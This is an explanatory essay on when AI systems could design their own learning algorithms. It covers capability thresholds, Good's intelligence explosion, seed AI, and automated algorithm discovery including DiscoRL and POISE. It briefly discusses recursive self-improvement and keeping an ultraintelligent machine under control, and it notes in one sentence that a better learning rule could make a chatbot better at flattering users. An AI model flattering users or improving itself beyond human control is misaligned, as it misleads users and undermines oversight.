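# Capability thresholds for AI systems that design their own learning algorithms

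## Learning algorithms, trained models and the idea of a threshold

Most AI systems in use today learn their abilities from large collections of data. Engineers write a procedure that works out from examples how to recognise a face or translate a sentence, rather than writing the rules themselves. The procedure is called a learning algorithm, and its output is a trained model. People designed most of the learning algorithms in use. The algorithm-design threshold is the level of ability at which an AI system could design useful new ones without human direction. Researchers care where this threshold lies because a better learning algorithm can improve every model it trains, possibly including the model that designs the next algorithm.

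The *Introduction* to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains the difference between a learning algorithm and a trained model using the example of a wake word, which activates a phone's assistant when spoken. A microphone delivers roughly 44,000 samples a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule by hand that determines from those numbers whether someone said the word. So the programmer writes one program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters (in a neural network, chiefly its weights), and a second program that finds good values for them from labelled recordings. The first program, with its parameter values fixed, is the model. The second, which the textbook calls a "meta-program", is the learning algorithm. Given recordings of a different word, it produces a different model.

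*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay on how advanced AI might come about, draws the same distinction between an "inner" and an "outer" algorithm. In a system that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm takes in pixels and outputs moves, while the outer one edits the inner one so that it tends to play better. The essay concedes that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, does something like learning while it processes a text, even though its weights are fixed. A trained model can therefore contain a learning procedure that no programmer wrote, which blurs the distinction.

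### A worked example

The smallest useful case has one weight. Take three data points, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and look for a rule of the form y = wx that fits them. The form of the rule is the architecture: it settles what kinds of program the learning can produce, here only "multiply by some number". The objective is a measure of how badly a given w does. A common choice is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and truth:

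L(w) = [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + (3w − 6)²] / 3 = (14/3)(w − 2)²

The update rule says how to change w. Gradient descent computes the slope of the error at the current w, which is (28/3)(w − 2), and moves w a little way downhill: new w = old w − step size × slope. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.05, the procedure runs like this:

| Step | w | Mean squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
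| 0 | 0 | 18.67 | −18.67 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 5.31 | −9.96 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.51 | −5.31 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 0.43 | −2.83 |

Each step removes a little under half of the remaining distance to 2, and after ten steps w is about 1.996. The trained model is then a very short program that multiplies its input by 1.996. The learning algorithm is the combination of architecture, objective and update rule that produced this model from the data. If the data were (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 9) instead, the same code would produce a model that multiplies its input by 3.

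The textbook uses "algorithm" only for the part that picks the parameters, and many researchers treat the architecture as separate. The wider sense, which includes the architecture, suits a discussion of automated design because a designer can get the same improvement in more than one way. For example, in *AI-GAs*, a paper on AI systems that produce other AI systems, Jeff Clune (2019) points out that a network's ability to rotate or rescale an image internally can come from a special component in the architecture or from learning in a network without that component.

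A large language model differs from the toy case mostly in size. Its architecture has billions of weights or more, its first objective is usually to predict the next piece of text, and its update rule is a refinement of gradient descent. Conventional training sets weights in this way, through many small steps based on data or reward.

### Four achievements that are easy to confuse

The claim that an AI system has "designed a learning algorithm" can refer to very different feats, and the three data points show how they differ.

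The most modest option is to tune an existing algorithm. The step size of 0.05 was arbitrary. At 3/28, or about 0.107, the procedure reaches w = 2 in a single step. Above 3/14, or about 0.214, each step overshoots by more than the last and w diverges. A search over step sizes would find both facts and could save a great deal of computing, but it would not produce a new algorithm. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* puts much of the automated search of its day in this class, including searches over network architectures, because people had written the algorithm and the search adjusted only a handful of settings.

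Inventing a new algorithm within a paradigm goes further. A paradigm is a family of systems that share a basic way of learning, such as neural networks trained by gradient descent. Someone might add a memory of earlier slopes to the update rule, so that w changes faster when successive slopes point the same way. This changes the procedure, but the system still learns by following slopes downhill. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, was a much larger invention of this kind. It changed what language models could do, but they were still trained by gradient descent.

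A new paradigm replaces the basic way of learning. In the three-point example, a program could drop the weight, store the examples, and answer a new question by drawing a line between the nearest stored ones. Statisticians have long had methods of this type, but finding one that rivals today's systems would be new. Computer vision went through a similarly deep shift. In Clune's account, researchers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from about 2012 let the algorithm learn the whole system from data.

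The last achievement is to obtain a trained model's abilities without conventional training. For the three points, anyone can see that y is twice x and write that as a line of code. A formula also gives the answer: multiply each x by its y, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared x values, which gives 28/14 = 2. Neither method uses gradient descent. Machine learning exists because nobody can do either for tasks like detecting the phone's wake word. An AI system that could write good weights or readable code for a task that hard would have done something remarkable, but it might have produced only one finished model, not a learning algorithm. Conversely, a new paradigm might need more computing power for training than the old one.

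The algorithm-design threshold falls at the second of these levels, which requires more than tuning but not a new paradigm. Evidence that a system can work at one level is weak evidence that it can work at the others. For example, a system that finds excellent step sizes may be unable to devise a method that doesn't use steps.

### Thresholds of ability and thresholds of risk

The word "threshold" has a history in safety regulation. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, beyond which people judge that a system needs additional precautions. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI companies' safety frameworks use this approach most often. A risk threshold instead limits harm directly, by specifying which combinations of severity and likelihood are unacceptable.

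*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) shows that other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An equivalent for AI might say that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Compute thresholds are cruder. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training compute is easy to check and even to forecast, but it is a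 very imperfect guide to what a model can do.

Koessler and colleagues would in principle prefer to base decisions on risk, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. Evaluators can, however, test whether a model can do a given task. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first state how much risk they would accept, then work out which abilities would take them past that limit, and rely mainly on tests of those abilities.

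The algorithm-design threshold concerns only a system's ability. The danger of crossing it depends on facts outside the system: how much computing power it can use, whether anyone inspects its designs before training a model with them, and whether its inventions cut the cost of training by 2 per cent or 90 per cent. A reader can therefore accept that a system has crossed the threshold and deny that anything alarming follows.

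Measurement is also difficult. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that risk thresholds be specific enough for separate evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. This standard seems equally reasonable for capability thresholds, and "useful new learning algorithms without human direction" does not yet meet it. Evaluators could disagree about how much a variant must differ from known methods to count as new, or about whether a person who chose the problem and the budget has directed the work.

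### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to seed AI

The idea that machines might take over the design of machines is older than most of the techniques above. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, explain to it how its own parts fitted together, and set it to work designing a bigger and much more economical successor. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

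The better-known version came three years later, when Good (1965) presented the idea as an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

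Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans at every intellectual activity, but his argument relies on only one of them, designing machines. A machine that was mediocre at chemistry and poor at diplomacy would still satisfy the argument if it designed learning machines better than any engineer. The algorithm-design threshold covers only that activity and is lower, since a system can design a useful algorithm without surpassing every human designer. Good's argument gives a reason to think that the machine could design a better one, but no reason to think that the next improvement would be as easy to find as the last, and whether runaway progress would follow is still disputed. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

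Practical work began more modestly. Eurisko, a program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, that could modify one another. Other researchers took up meta-learning, the use of one learning or search process to find or improve another learning algorithm. Clune describes this research as decades old and expects a great deal from it. He argues that learned components have replaced hand-made ones in many fields once there was enough data and computing power, and he sees no reason for learning algorithms to be an exception. He adds that the method has worked at least once, when Darwinian evolution, a simple and unintelligent process, produced the human mind, although this took an amount of computation that he calls unfathomable.

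*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* makes that computation central to its argument. It argues that automated search suits programs that take little enough computation to be tried millions of times and are too complicated for anyone to write. An image classifier has both properties, but a learning algorithm has neither, since a single trial may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the underlying principles are simple enough for a person to state. The essay also claims that humans had directly invented every learning algorithm its readers would have heard of, which is now out of date. The argument about computation still applies to searches that try candidates more or less blindly. It applies much less to a system that, like an engineer, reasons about why a method fails and runs a few well-chosen experiments. Language-model agents (language models that run in a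 loop with tools, so that they can write and test code) are an attempt to build such a system.

The best-known name for a self-designing machine is "seed AI", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term, and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the new intelligence to redesign itself again. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a program that starts with minimal intelligence and improves from there. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives a fuller account, in which self-improvement yields nothing until the system has some intelligence to apply, and even then the system can at first improve only small parts of itself, with clear measures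 of success that the programmers supply.

The 2002 paper makes two distinctions that remain useful. One is between weak and strong self-improvement. Human culture is weakly self-improving because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but human brains stay much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements also make whatever produces them more intelligent. AI research in which people design every learning algorithm is weakly self-improving, and it would become strongly self-improving to the extent that AI systems design the algorithms that train their successors.

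The other distinction is between being able to invent algorithms and inventing good ones. Yudkowsky describes stages in a system's understanding of code. At the lowest stage, the system can speed up a program without changing its algorithm. At a later stage, it can invent and test new algorithms, though they need not be good or better than those the programmers already have. He uses a separate scale for how much of the improvement comes from the AI and how much from people, so a system could invent algorithms and still contribute little.

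A seed AI works on itself, whereas a system past the algorithm-design threshold might design a learning algorithm for an unrelated model and remain unchanged. The notion of "its own source code" is also dated, because a neural network's code is comparatively short and its abilities reside in the weights. A system could read and rewrite every line of the program that trained it and still have little idea how its own weights work. Yudkowsky (2006), in a later mailing-list message, said that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the paper. The threshold that concerned him most was the point past which improvement could continue without human programmers, and he had written in the paper that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located".

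## Finding learning rules by automated search

Automated search can find learning rules without understanding code, whereas a seed AI would need to understand code before it could improve it. In automated search, an outer process proposes a learning rule, trains networks with it, scores their performance, and uses the scores to propose the next rule. The outer process can be very simple, but it needs a space of possible rules, a set of tasks, a score, and a method for generating the next candidate. So far, people have supplied all four.

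The earlier one-weight model, y = wx, is enough to show the two main methods. Suppose that only the step size may vary, and that the score is the error after a single training step from w = 0. A blind search tries step sizes at random and keeps the one that leaves the smallest error. A gradient-based search calculates how the error after training would change with a slightly different step size. One training step takes w from 0 to 18.67 × step size. At the original step size of 0.05, the chain rule of calculus then gives:

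slope of error with respect to step size = (slope of w with respect to step size) × (slope of error with respect to w) = 18.67 × (−9.96) ≈ −186

The slope of −186 is a meta-gradient, which measures how the result of training depends on the training procedure. It is negative, so a larger step size would have left a smaller error. Raising the step size by 0.0001 × 186, to about 0.0686, and training again from w = 0 cuts the error from 5.31 to 2.42. Repeating the adjustment brings the step size to about 0.107, the best value.

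Adjusting one step size is only tuning. To produce a new algorithm, the outer process needs far more to vary.

### Searching over programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched over programs with three parts: Setup prepared a small memory, Predict produced an answer for an example, and Learn ran once the correct answer was available and could change the memory. Each line of a program used one of 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The team deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

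The search kept a population of programs, all empty at first. In each cycle it deleted the oldest program, drew about ten of the others at random, copied the best of these and made one random change to the copy, such as inserting a line or altering an input. Even after the team had cut the list of operations to the necessary ones and fixed the program's length, only about one random program in ten million fitted straight-line data better than a hand-written reference that used gradient descent. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and on harder ones random search found nothing. The project was feasible because the programs were tiny. Each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 of them a second, and the largest experiments ran 10,000 processes for about five days, enough to test roughly ten trillion candidates.

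The best-known result is the rediscovery of backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network with several layers. Real and colleagues generated data with random two-layer networks and used evolutionary search to find programs that could reproduce it. When they scored programs on a single network, the search found a program that learned nothing and had that network's weights written in as constants. When they scored programs on up to 100 networks with different weights, fixed constants could not fit them all, and the search found code that learned the weights by gradient descent. The choice of tasks therefore determined whether the search returned a trained model or a learning algorithm. The team also made the discovery easier by limiting this search to the operations that a two-layer network needs.

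A second experiment dropped that restriction and used pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled pictures. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on categories that the search had not used. After tuning, the best one classified 84.06 per cent of the test pictures correctly, against 82.22 per cent for the hand-designed network. It rescaled its gradients and summed its weights during training, both close to known techniques. When the team shortened the training time, all 30 runs evolved a step size that shrank as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 runs with longer training.

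The search space still excluded many algorithms. Programs had no loops and processed one example at a time, so they could not express batch normalisation, a common technique that works on many examples together. People also had to interpret the winning programs. Some constants worked only by coincidence on the search tasks, and the team had to find and replace them by hand.

Later searches over programs took on harder problems but changed less of the algorithm. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) evolved only the loss function, the formula that an agent's training minimises, and left the rest of the agent to human designers. *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (2022) expanded the search space to between about 10³⁰⁰ and 10⁴⁰⁰ possible loss functions, and allowed the search to start from a successful human-designed algorithm instead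 of a random one.

### Searching over the weights of a learning rule

A learning rule can also be a neural network. The outer process then adjusts the network's weights, which makes gradient-based search possible, but the resulting rule cannot be read as code.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the update rule with a neural network called a learned optimizer. For each weight of the model in training, the network takes in the slope, along with running averages, the current error and the fraction of training completed, and outputs the change to make to that weight. A large model has so many weights that only a tiny network is practical to run for each one. A bigger network, which runs once for each block of weights, generates the settings of the tiny ones.

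Metz and colleagues trained VeLO by having it repeatedly train small models from start to finish and scoring it on the final training error. The small models included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. The exact gradient of this score through thousands of training steps is extremely unstable, so they estimated it by randomly perturbing VeLO's weights and measuring the effect. Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip).

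On 83 small test tasks, VeLO needed no tuning and trained every model faster than Adam, a standard human-designed update rule, with a tuned step size. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks. It took small steps at the start and end of training, as human experts usually arrange, without being programmed to do so. But it did worse on tasks unlike those it had trained on, including the large models and long runs for which a better optimizer would be most valuable. Its performance fell behind above roughly 500 million weights, and on a language model with 8 billion it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer. It also deteriorated on runs of more than about 200,000 steps.

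The enormous one-time cost of training VeLO is justified only if such transfer makes it useful for many later tasks. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) examined this tradeoff and noted the awkward requirement that the user tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will last. Metz and colleagues had themselves found that it had difficulty continuing a run past the declared end. OPEN (2024), a later learned optimizer with a narrower purpose, addresses difficulties specific to reinforcement learning, where the data shift as the agent learns, according to Luo and Li's *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026).

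### How the 2025 rule works

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, from rewards instead of labelled examples. Many conventional learning rules have the agent predict future reward. In DQN, a rule from 2015, the target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the future reward predicted from the next situation. People chose what the agent should predict and wrote the formula for the target. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a paper from 2020, proposed to discover automatically both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction.

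Several of the same researchers then did this on a much larger scale at Google DeepMind and published the result in *Nature*. Their method, DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*), centres on a "meta-network", a neural network that serves as the learning rule for a whole population of agents. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, sets out the steps.

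In each situation s, the agent outputs a policy π, which gives a probability for each possible action. It also outputs two lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, y(s) and z(s, a), where z also depends on the action a. Its other two outputs, an estimate of each action's value and an auxiliary prediction about the policy, have fixed meanings.

The meta-network works backwards through a short stretch of the agent's experience. It takes in the agent's outputs, the rewards and the points at which games ended, and it produces targets for the policy and the two free lists, written π̂, ŷ and ẑ. Gradient descent then changes the agent's weights θ to reduce the loss:

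L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux

Here D measures the distance between a target and an output, and L_aux trains the two outputs with fixed meanings. Because the targets can depend on the agent's later predictions, the rule can use a later prediction to correct an earlier one. DQN's designers built in this kind of correction, whereas DiscoRL's meta-network started with random weights and acquired it through the search.

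The outer process improves the meta-network's weights, η, so that agents trained with it collect more reward, J:

∇J(η) ≈ average of (slope of θ with respect to η) × (slope of J with respect to θ)

This has the same form as the step-size calculation. The first factor measures how the agent's weights would have differed under a slightly different rule, and the second measures how that difference would have changed the reward. The calculation runs back through a window of recent updates and averages over many agents, each in its own environment. The step-size example had one number to adjust, while the released meta-network has 754,778, according to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a conversion of the rule to another software library. After the search, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and the rule can train new agents from scratch.

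### How far the rule carries over

Oh and colleagues ran the search twice. The first run used 57 Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. The second, which produced Disco103, added ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds).

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reports that Disco57 averaged 13.86 over the middle half of its results on the Atari games, beating the published human-designed rules. Atari scores usually run on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. The search had developed the rule on these same games, so unfamiliar tasks are better evidence. Disco57 also beat published methods on ProcGen, was competitive on the survival game Crafter, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition for NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. Disco103 did about as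 well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to the best known result on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

Oh and colleagues report that performance rose with the number, variety and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. The results from 57 and 103 environments fit that claim but don't isolate the cause, because the second search also used nearly twice as much computation (about 123,000 TPU core-hours against 66,000). The second search also included ProcGen and DMLab-30, so Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither search used, give a fairer comparison.

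Two preprints from November 2026 tested Disco103 under conditions less like those of the original search. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used it to train small agents for 4 million steps, whereas agents in the original search had trained for 20 to 200 million. Four of the six tasks were Atari games, with the console's memory as input instead of the screen image. Disco103 scored below DQN on four tasks and above it on two. For example, it averaged 94 against DQN's 188 on a lunar-landing task, but 874 against 409 on the Atari game Qbert. With five agents per task and such different conditions, these results do little to overturn the earlier Atari result, but they suggest that a user with a small problem can't count on the discovered rule to beat DQN, which dates from 2015.

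Luo and Li paired Disco103 with a partner that was learning at the same time, which never happened during the original search. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, a standard human-designed rule scored 18.49 with its usual partner but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 did less well on a short navigation task. The team's score rose by 1.07, but the partner was responsible for the gain. When Luo and Li put the trained Disco103 agent back with its untrained partner, the pair scored 0.12 lower than at the start. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook the human-designed rule on that task.

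### What people still decided

| System | Search space | Score | Tasks | Outer algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Three-part programs built from 65 operations, without loops | Median accuracy across tasks | Small two-category image problems | Random changes and selection |
| VeLO | Weights of a two-level network that turns slopes into updates | Final training error | Small training problems, sampled from families that people chose | Gradient descent, with slopes estimated by random perturbation |
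| DiscoRL | Weights of a network that sets targets; agent design and distance measure fixed | Reward | 57 or 103 existing environments | Gradient descent on the meta-gradient |
| GREMLIN | As DiscoRL, with smaller agents | Reward | 16 games made from random neural networks | Gradient descent on the meta-gradient |

The last row is an attempt to partly automate one of these decisions. Gaspard tested whether randomly generated games, which a computer can produce without limit, could replace human-designed ones. After 225 million steps of search, agents trained with the new rule did better on all 26 test games than agents trained with its untrained version, but they did worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. Gaspard had still specified the family of games and kept only those that a variant of DQN could learn to play.

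People have also had little evidence to guide their choice of outer algorithm. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted a severe lack of comparison between the available methods. None of the four systems could have revised its own outer algorithm or detected that its score or tasks were badly chosen. DiscoRL produced a useful new learning algorithm, but it needed human direction and so did not cross the algorithm-design threshold.

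### How much of the design came from the search

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* and who forecasts a sudden jump in AI's abilities, thinks that such searches supply a small part of an algorithm that humans mostly design. In the essay's comments, a critic objected that the 2021 search over loss functions had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the principle behind DQN's targets. Byrnes answered that anyone who wanted to run the winning algorithm would first have to write probably thousands of lines of code from human knowledge. The search would contribute the loss function, which by his estimate contained at most 104 bits of information, enough to pick one item out of about 2 × 10³¹. The rediscovery didn't surprise him either, because the researchers had made sure that their search space included the answer. *Evolving Reinforcement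 Learning Algorithms* supports this point, stating that the search language should be able to represent existing algorithms. Even the wider search of 2022 chose among at most 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 1,300 bits, roughly the information in a text message.

The 104-bit estimate applied to the 2021 loss function, not to DiscoRL. If only one bit in each of the meta-network's 754,778 weights mattered, the 2025 search would have supplied about 7,000 times as much information. Byrnes had doubted that an outer search could supply enough information to build a learning algorithm that its own programmers could not understand, because such searches are slow. That is a good reason to doubt blind search, where choosing the best of ten trillion candidates yields only about 43 bits. A meta-gradient provides much more information, because every update gives a direction for every weight. Although people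 built everything around it, the resulting rule is also hard to understand. Researchers know that some of its unnamed predictions spike before large rewards, but they cannot fully explain what the predictions mean.

Byrnes has since limited his historical claim to large-scale learning algorithms, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer. He says people developed all of them through research, not blind search. DiscoRL is a weak counterexample because its search was not blind and its successes are in games, which are very different from training a large language model. VeLO failed when it was tried on a language model with 8 billion weights.

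In his *Nature* commentary on DiscoRL, the machine-learning researcher Joel Lehman notes that the rule came from a meta-gradient, which produces a single line of small improvements, each justified by results, with no insight and no exploration of diverse ideas. He doubts that such a process can lead to boundless innovation. His description is correct, but his forecast is less certain, because conventional training also proceeds by small steps and has produced abilities that nobody designed.

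Lehman's point about the search space seems stronger. He argues that the main conceptual advance was a new way to express a reinforcement-learning rule, which people devised. The space had to be large enough to contain new rules and smooth enough for small changes to produce improvements. A radically different idea of reinforcement learning lies outside that space, so searching longer would not find it. The search also cannot correct a badly chosen reward. If users reward a chatbot for flattery, a better learning rule may make it better at flattering them.

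Lehman still thinks people will probably not design the advanced reinforcement-learning algorithms of the future. He says evolutionary methods are one possible route, although they require a lot of computation. He notes that current opinion seems to favour having language models write candidate algorithms as code and explore more like a community of researchers.

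## Language-model agents that design and test learning algorithms

A language-model agent that designs learning algorithms starts with knowledge from the text its model was trained on, which includes textbooks, research papers and a great deal of published training code. Unlike evolutionary search or a meta-gradient, it can use this knowledge to find a reason for a change before using any computing power to test it.

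### How the loop works

POISE, a system that looks for better ways to train language models by reinforcement learning, is a typical example. The loop that Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, describe runs as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of the algorithms it has already tried. It favours parents that scored well, that differ from the others, or that a statistical model expects to lead to better descendants.
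2. A language model reads the parent's results, notes on earlier attempts and ideas from the research literature. It drafts several changes, and the system keeps the one that ranks highest for consistency, feasibility, novelty and expected improvement.
3. The language model writes the change as code, checks the code against the proposal and repairs any faults that a quick test brings up.
4. The system trains a model with the new algorithm and scores it on a fixed set of tests.
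5. The language model reads the training curves along with the scores, writes a diagnosis of what helped or hurt, and adds it to the archive.

AutoML-Zero's blind search tested roughly ten trillion candidates, while POISE tested 64. POISE could hardly have tested many more, because each candidate had to train a language model from start to finish. Picking the best of 64 candidates yields only six bits of information, so almost everything in the winning algorithm came from the starting algorithm, the language model's prior knowledge and the training logs it read during the search. That prior knowledge makes the search practical, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the model invented an algorithm or partly remembered it from a paper.

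### Rewriting GRPO

POISE started from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model in training writes a group of G answers, and a checker gives each answer a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward, and σ measures the spread of its rewards: σ = √(average of (r_j − μ)² + a tiny constant). Researchers call A_i the answer's advantage. GRPO changes the model's weights θ by small gradient steps that increase

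J(θ) = average of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D(π_θ, π_ref)

where ρ_i is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. (In practice the calculation runs over each piece of text in the answer.) The first term makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. The clip removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a fraction ε at a time. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

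Suppose G is 8. If one answer is right, μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem's rewards.

Xia and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro rewrite this procedure. Every variant trained the same small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on the same 5,000 mathematics problems, using eight data-centre graphics processors. The score was a weighted average over six mathematics tests. GRPO scored 47.8, and 24 of the 63 variants beat it. The best scored 52.5 and the worst 14.1.

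The winning line of descent took four steps. The first limited large updates and gained 0.3 points. The second, BN-GRPO, divided advantages by the spread of rewards across the whole batch of problems, and the score fell to 44.2. The language model's diagnosis was that this diluted the signal from rare successes on hard problems. AV-GRPO then returned to a separate σ for each group, calculated from what the system called the analytic variance, and scored 50.9:

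σ = √(average of r_j² − μ²)

Xia and colleagues say this formula makes rare successes count for more. But the average of the squares minus the square of the average is the variance, so the formula gives the same number as GRPO's own σ, except that GRPO adds a tiny constant and AV-GRPO imposes a minimum. With one right answer in eight, both methods give that answer an advantage of +2.65. The new formula could explain why AV-GRPO beat its parent, but it can hardly explain why AV-GRPO beat GRPO. AV-GRPO also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a weaker bonus for varied output, and Xia and colleagues warn that the gain reflects several changes combined.

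The fourth step, VM-AV-GRPO, fixed a more clear-cut flaw. If a malformed answer gets a reward of −1 and a well-formed but wrong answer gets 0, a group with four of each has an average reward of −0.5. Each wrong answer is then better than average and gets an advantage of +1. VM-AV-GRPO calculates μ and σ from the well-formed answers only and gives malformed ones a fixed penalty. It also adds a small allowance to μ, as if the group had contained an occasional success, so wrong answers get a negative advantage even when no answer is right.

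The size of the improvement is uncertain. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics competition. VM-AV-GRPO solved 13 problems and GRPO solved 8, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Those five extra problems account for about 3.3 points of the 4.6-point rise in the overall score. The search also used the overall score to select its algorithms, and the highest of 63 noisy results will usually overstate how good the winner is. Testing on new problems would give a fairer comparison.

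The language model's written diagnoses are useful but fallible. One variant, FA-GRPO, gave a fixed penalty to each answer in groups where every answer was wrong, and it scored 49.9. The language model then concluded that equal penalties push the model being trained away from all its answers without directing it toward better ones. FA-GRPO's successor ranked the wrong answers against one another instead. Its score fell to 49.0, although the reasoning behind the change seems sensible.

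People could also steer the search with written instructions. When Xia and colleagues asked for algorithms that shorten answers without losing accuracy, four of ten new variants produced shorter answers and still beat GRPO's score. The best cut the average length from 474 words to 336 and scored 51.7. Another variant made answers a third longer and scored 27.8.

### Learning to play games with hidden information

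AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs with a simpler loop than POISE's. It takes a program that has done well, has a language model edit it, and scores the result. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applied it to algorithms that learn strategies for games with hidden information, such as poker. The prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as an expert in game theory and showed it earlier programs that had worked. It also included a randomly chosen instruction, such as to combine the strengths of those programs or to try something unconventional.

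The score was exploitability, the average amount that a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply while the others kept their strategies. For a set of strategies s and N players, where u_i is player i's expected payoff:

Expl(s) = (1/N) × sum over players of (u_i with the best reply − u_i(s))

In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, two players who always choose rock have an exploitability of 1, because either could switch to paper and win every time. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, neither can gain by switching and exploitability is 0.

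The first family of algorithms was counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. CFR plays a game against itself for many rounds. At each decision it works out how much more each action would have earned than the strategy it followed, and calls this the action's regret. It adds up the regrets over the rounds to get a total R for each action, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals:

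probability of action a = max(R(a), 0) / sum of max(R(b), 0) over all actions b

The final strategy is an average over the rounds. AlphaEvolve could rewrite three functions that accumulate regrets, convert the totals into probabilities, and compute the average.

A search guided by four small games produced the algorithm VAD-CFR. Compared with seven human-designed versions, it had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games after 1,000 rounds. The 18 games included the four from the search, and several others were larger or smaller versions of those four.

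Li and colleagues then removed VAD-CFR's components one at a time. Without the component that gave the algorithm its name, which tracked how volatile the regrets were, exploitability was typically about seven times as high on the four search games but only 7 per cent higher on the other 14. The language model had designed a component that helped little beyond the games it was scored on.

Three components mattered on unfamiliar games too, so the researchers kept those and discarded the rest. The simplified algorithm, WOP-CFR, works as follows:

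- Before adding each new regret, it shrinks the old total, and it shrinks negative totals much faster than positive ones. In round 100, a positive total keeps 99.9 per cent of its value and a negative one only 39 per cent, so an action that did badly early on soon gets another chance.
- When it chooses actions, it counts the latest regret a second time as a forecast of the next one, with a weight that fades over time. It also raises the positive totals to the power of 1.5, which favours the best actions more strongly.
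- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy and gives later rounds more weight.

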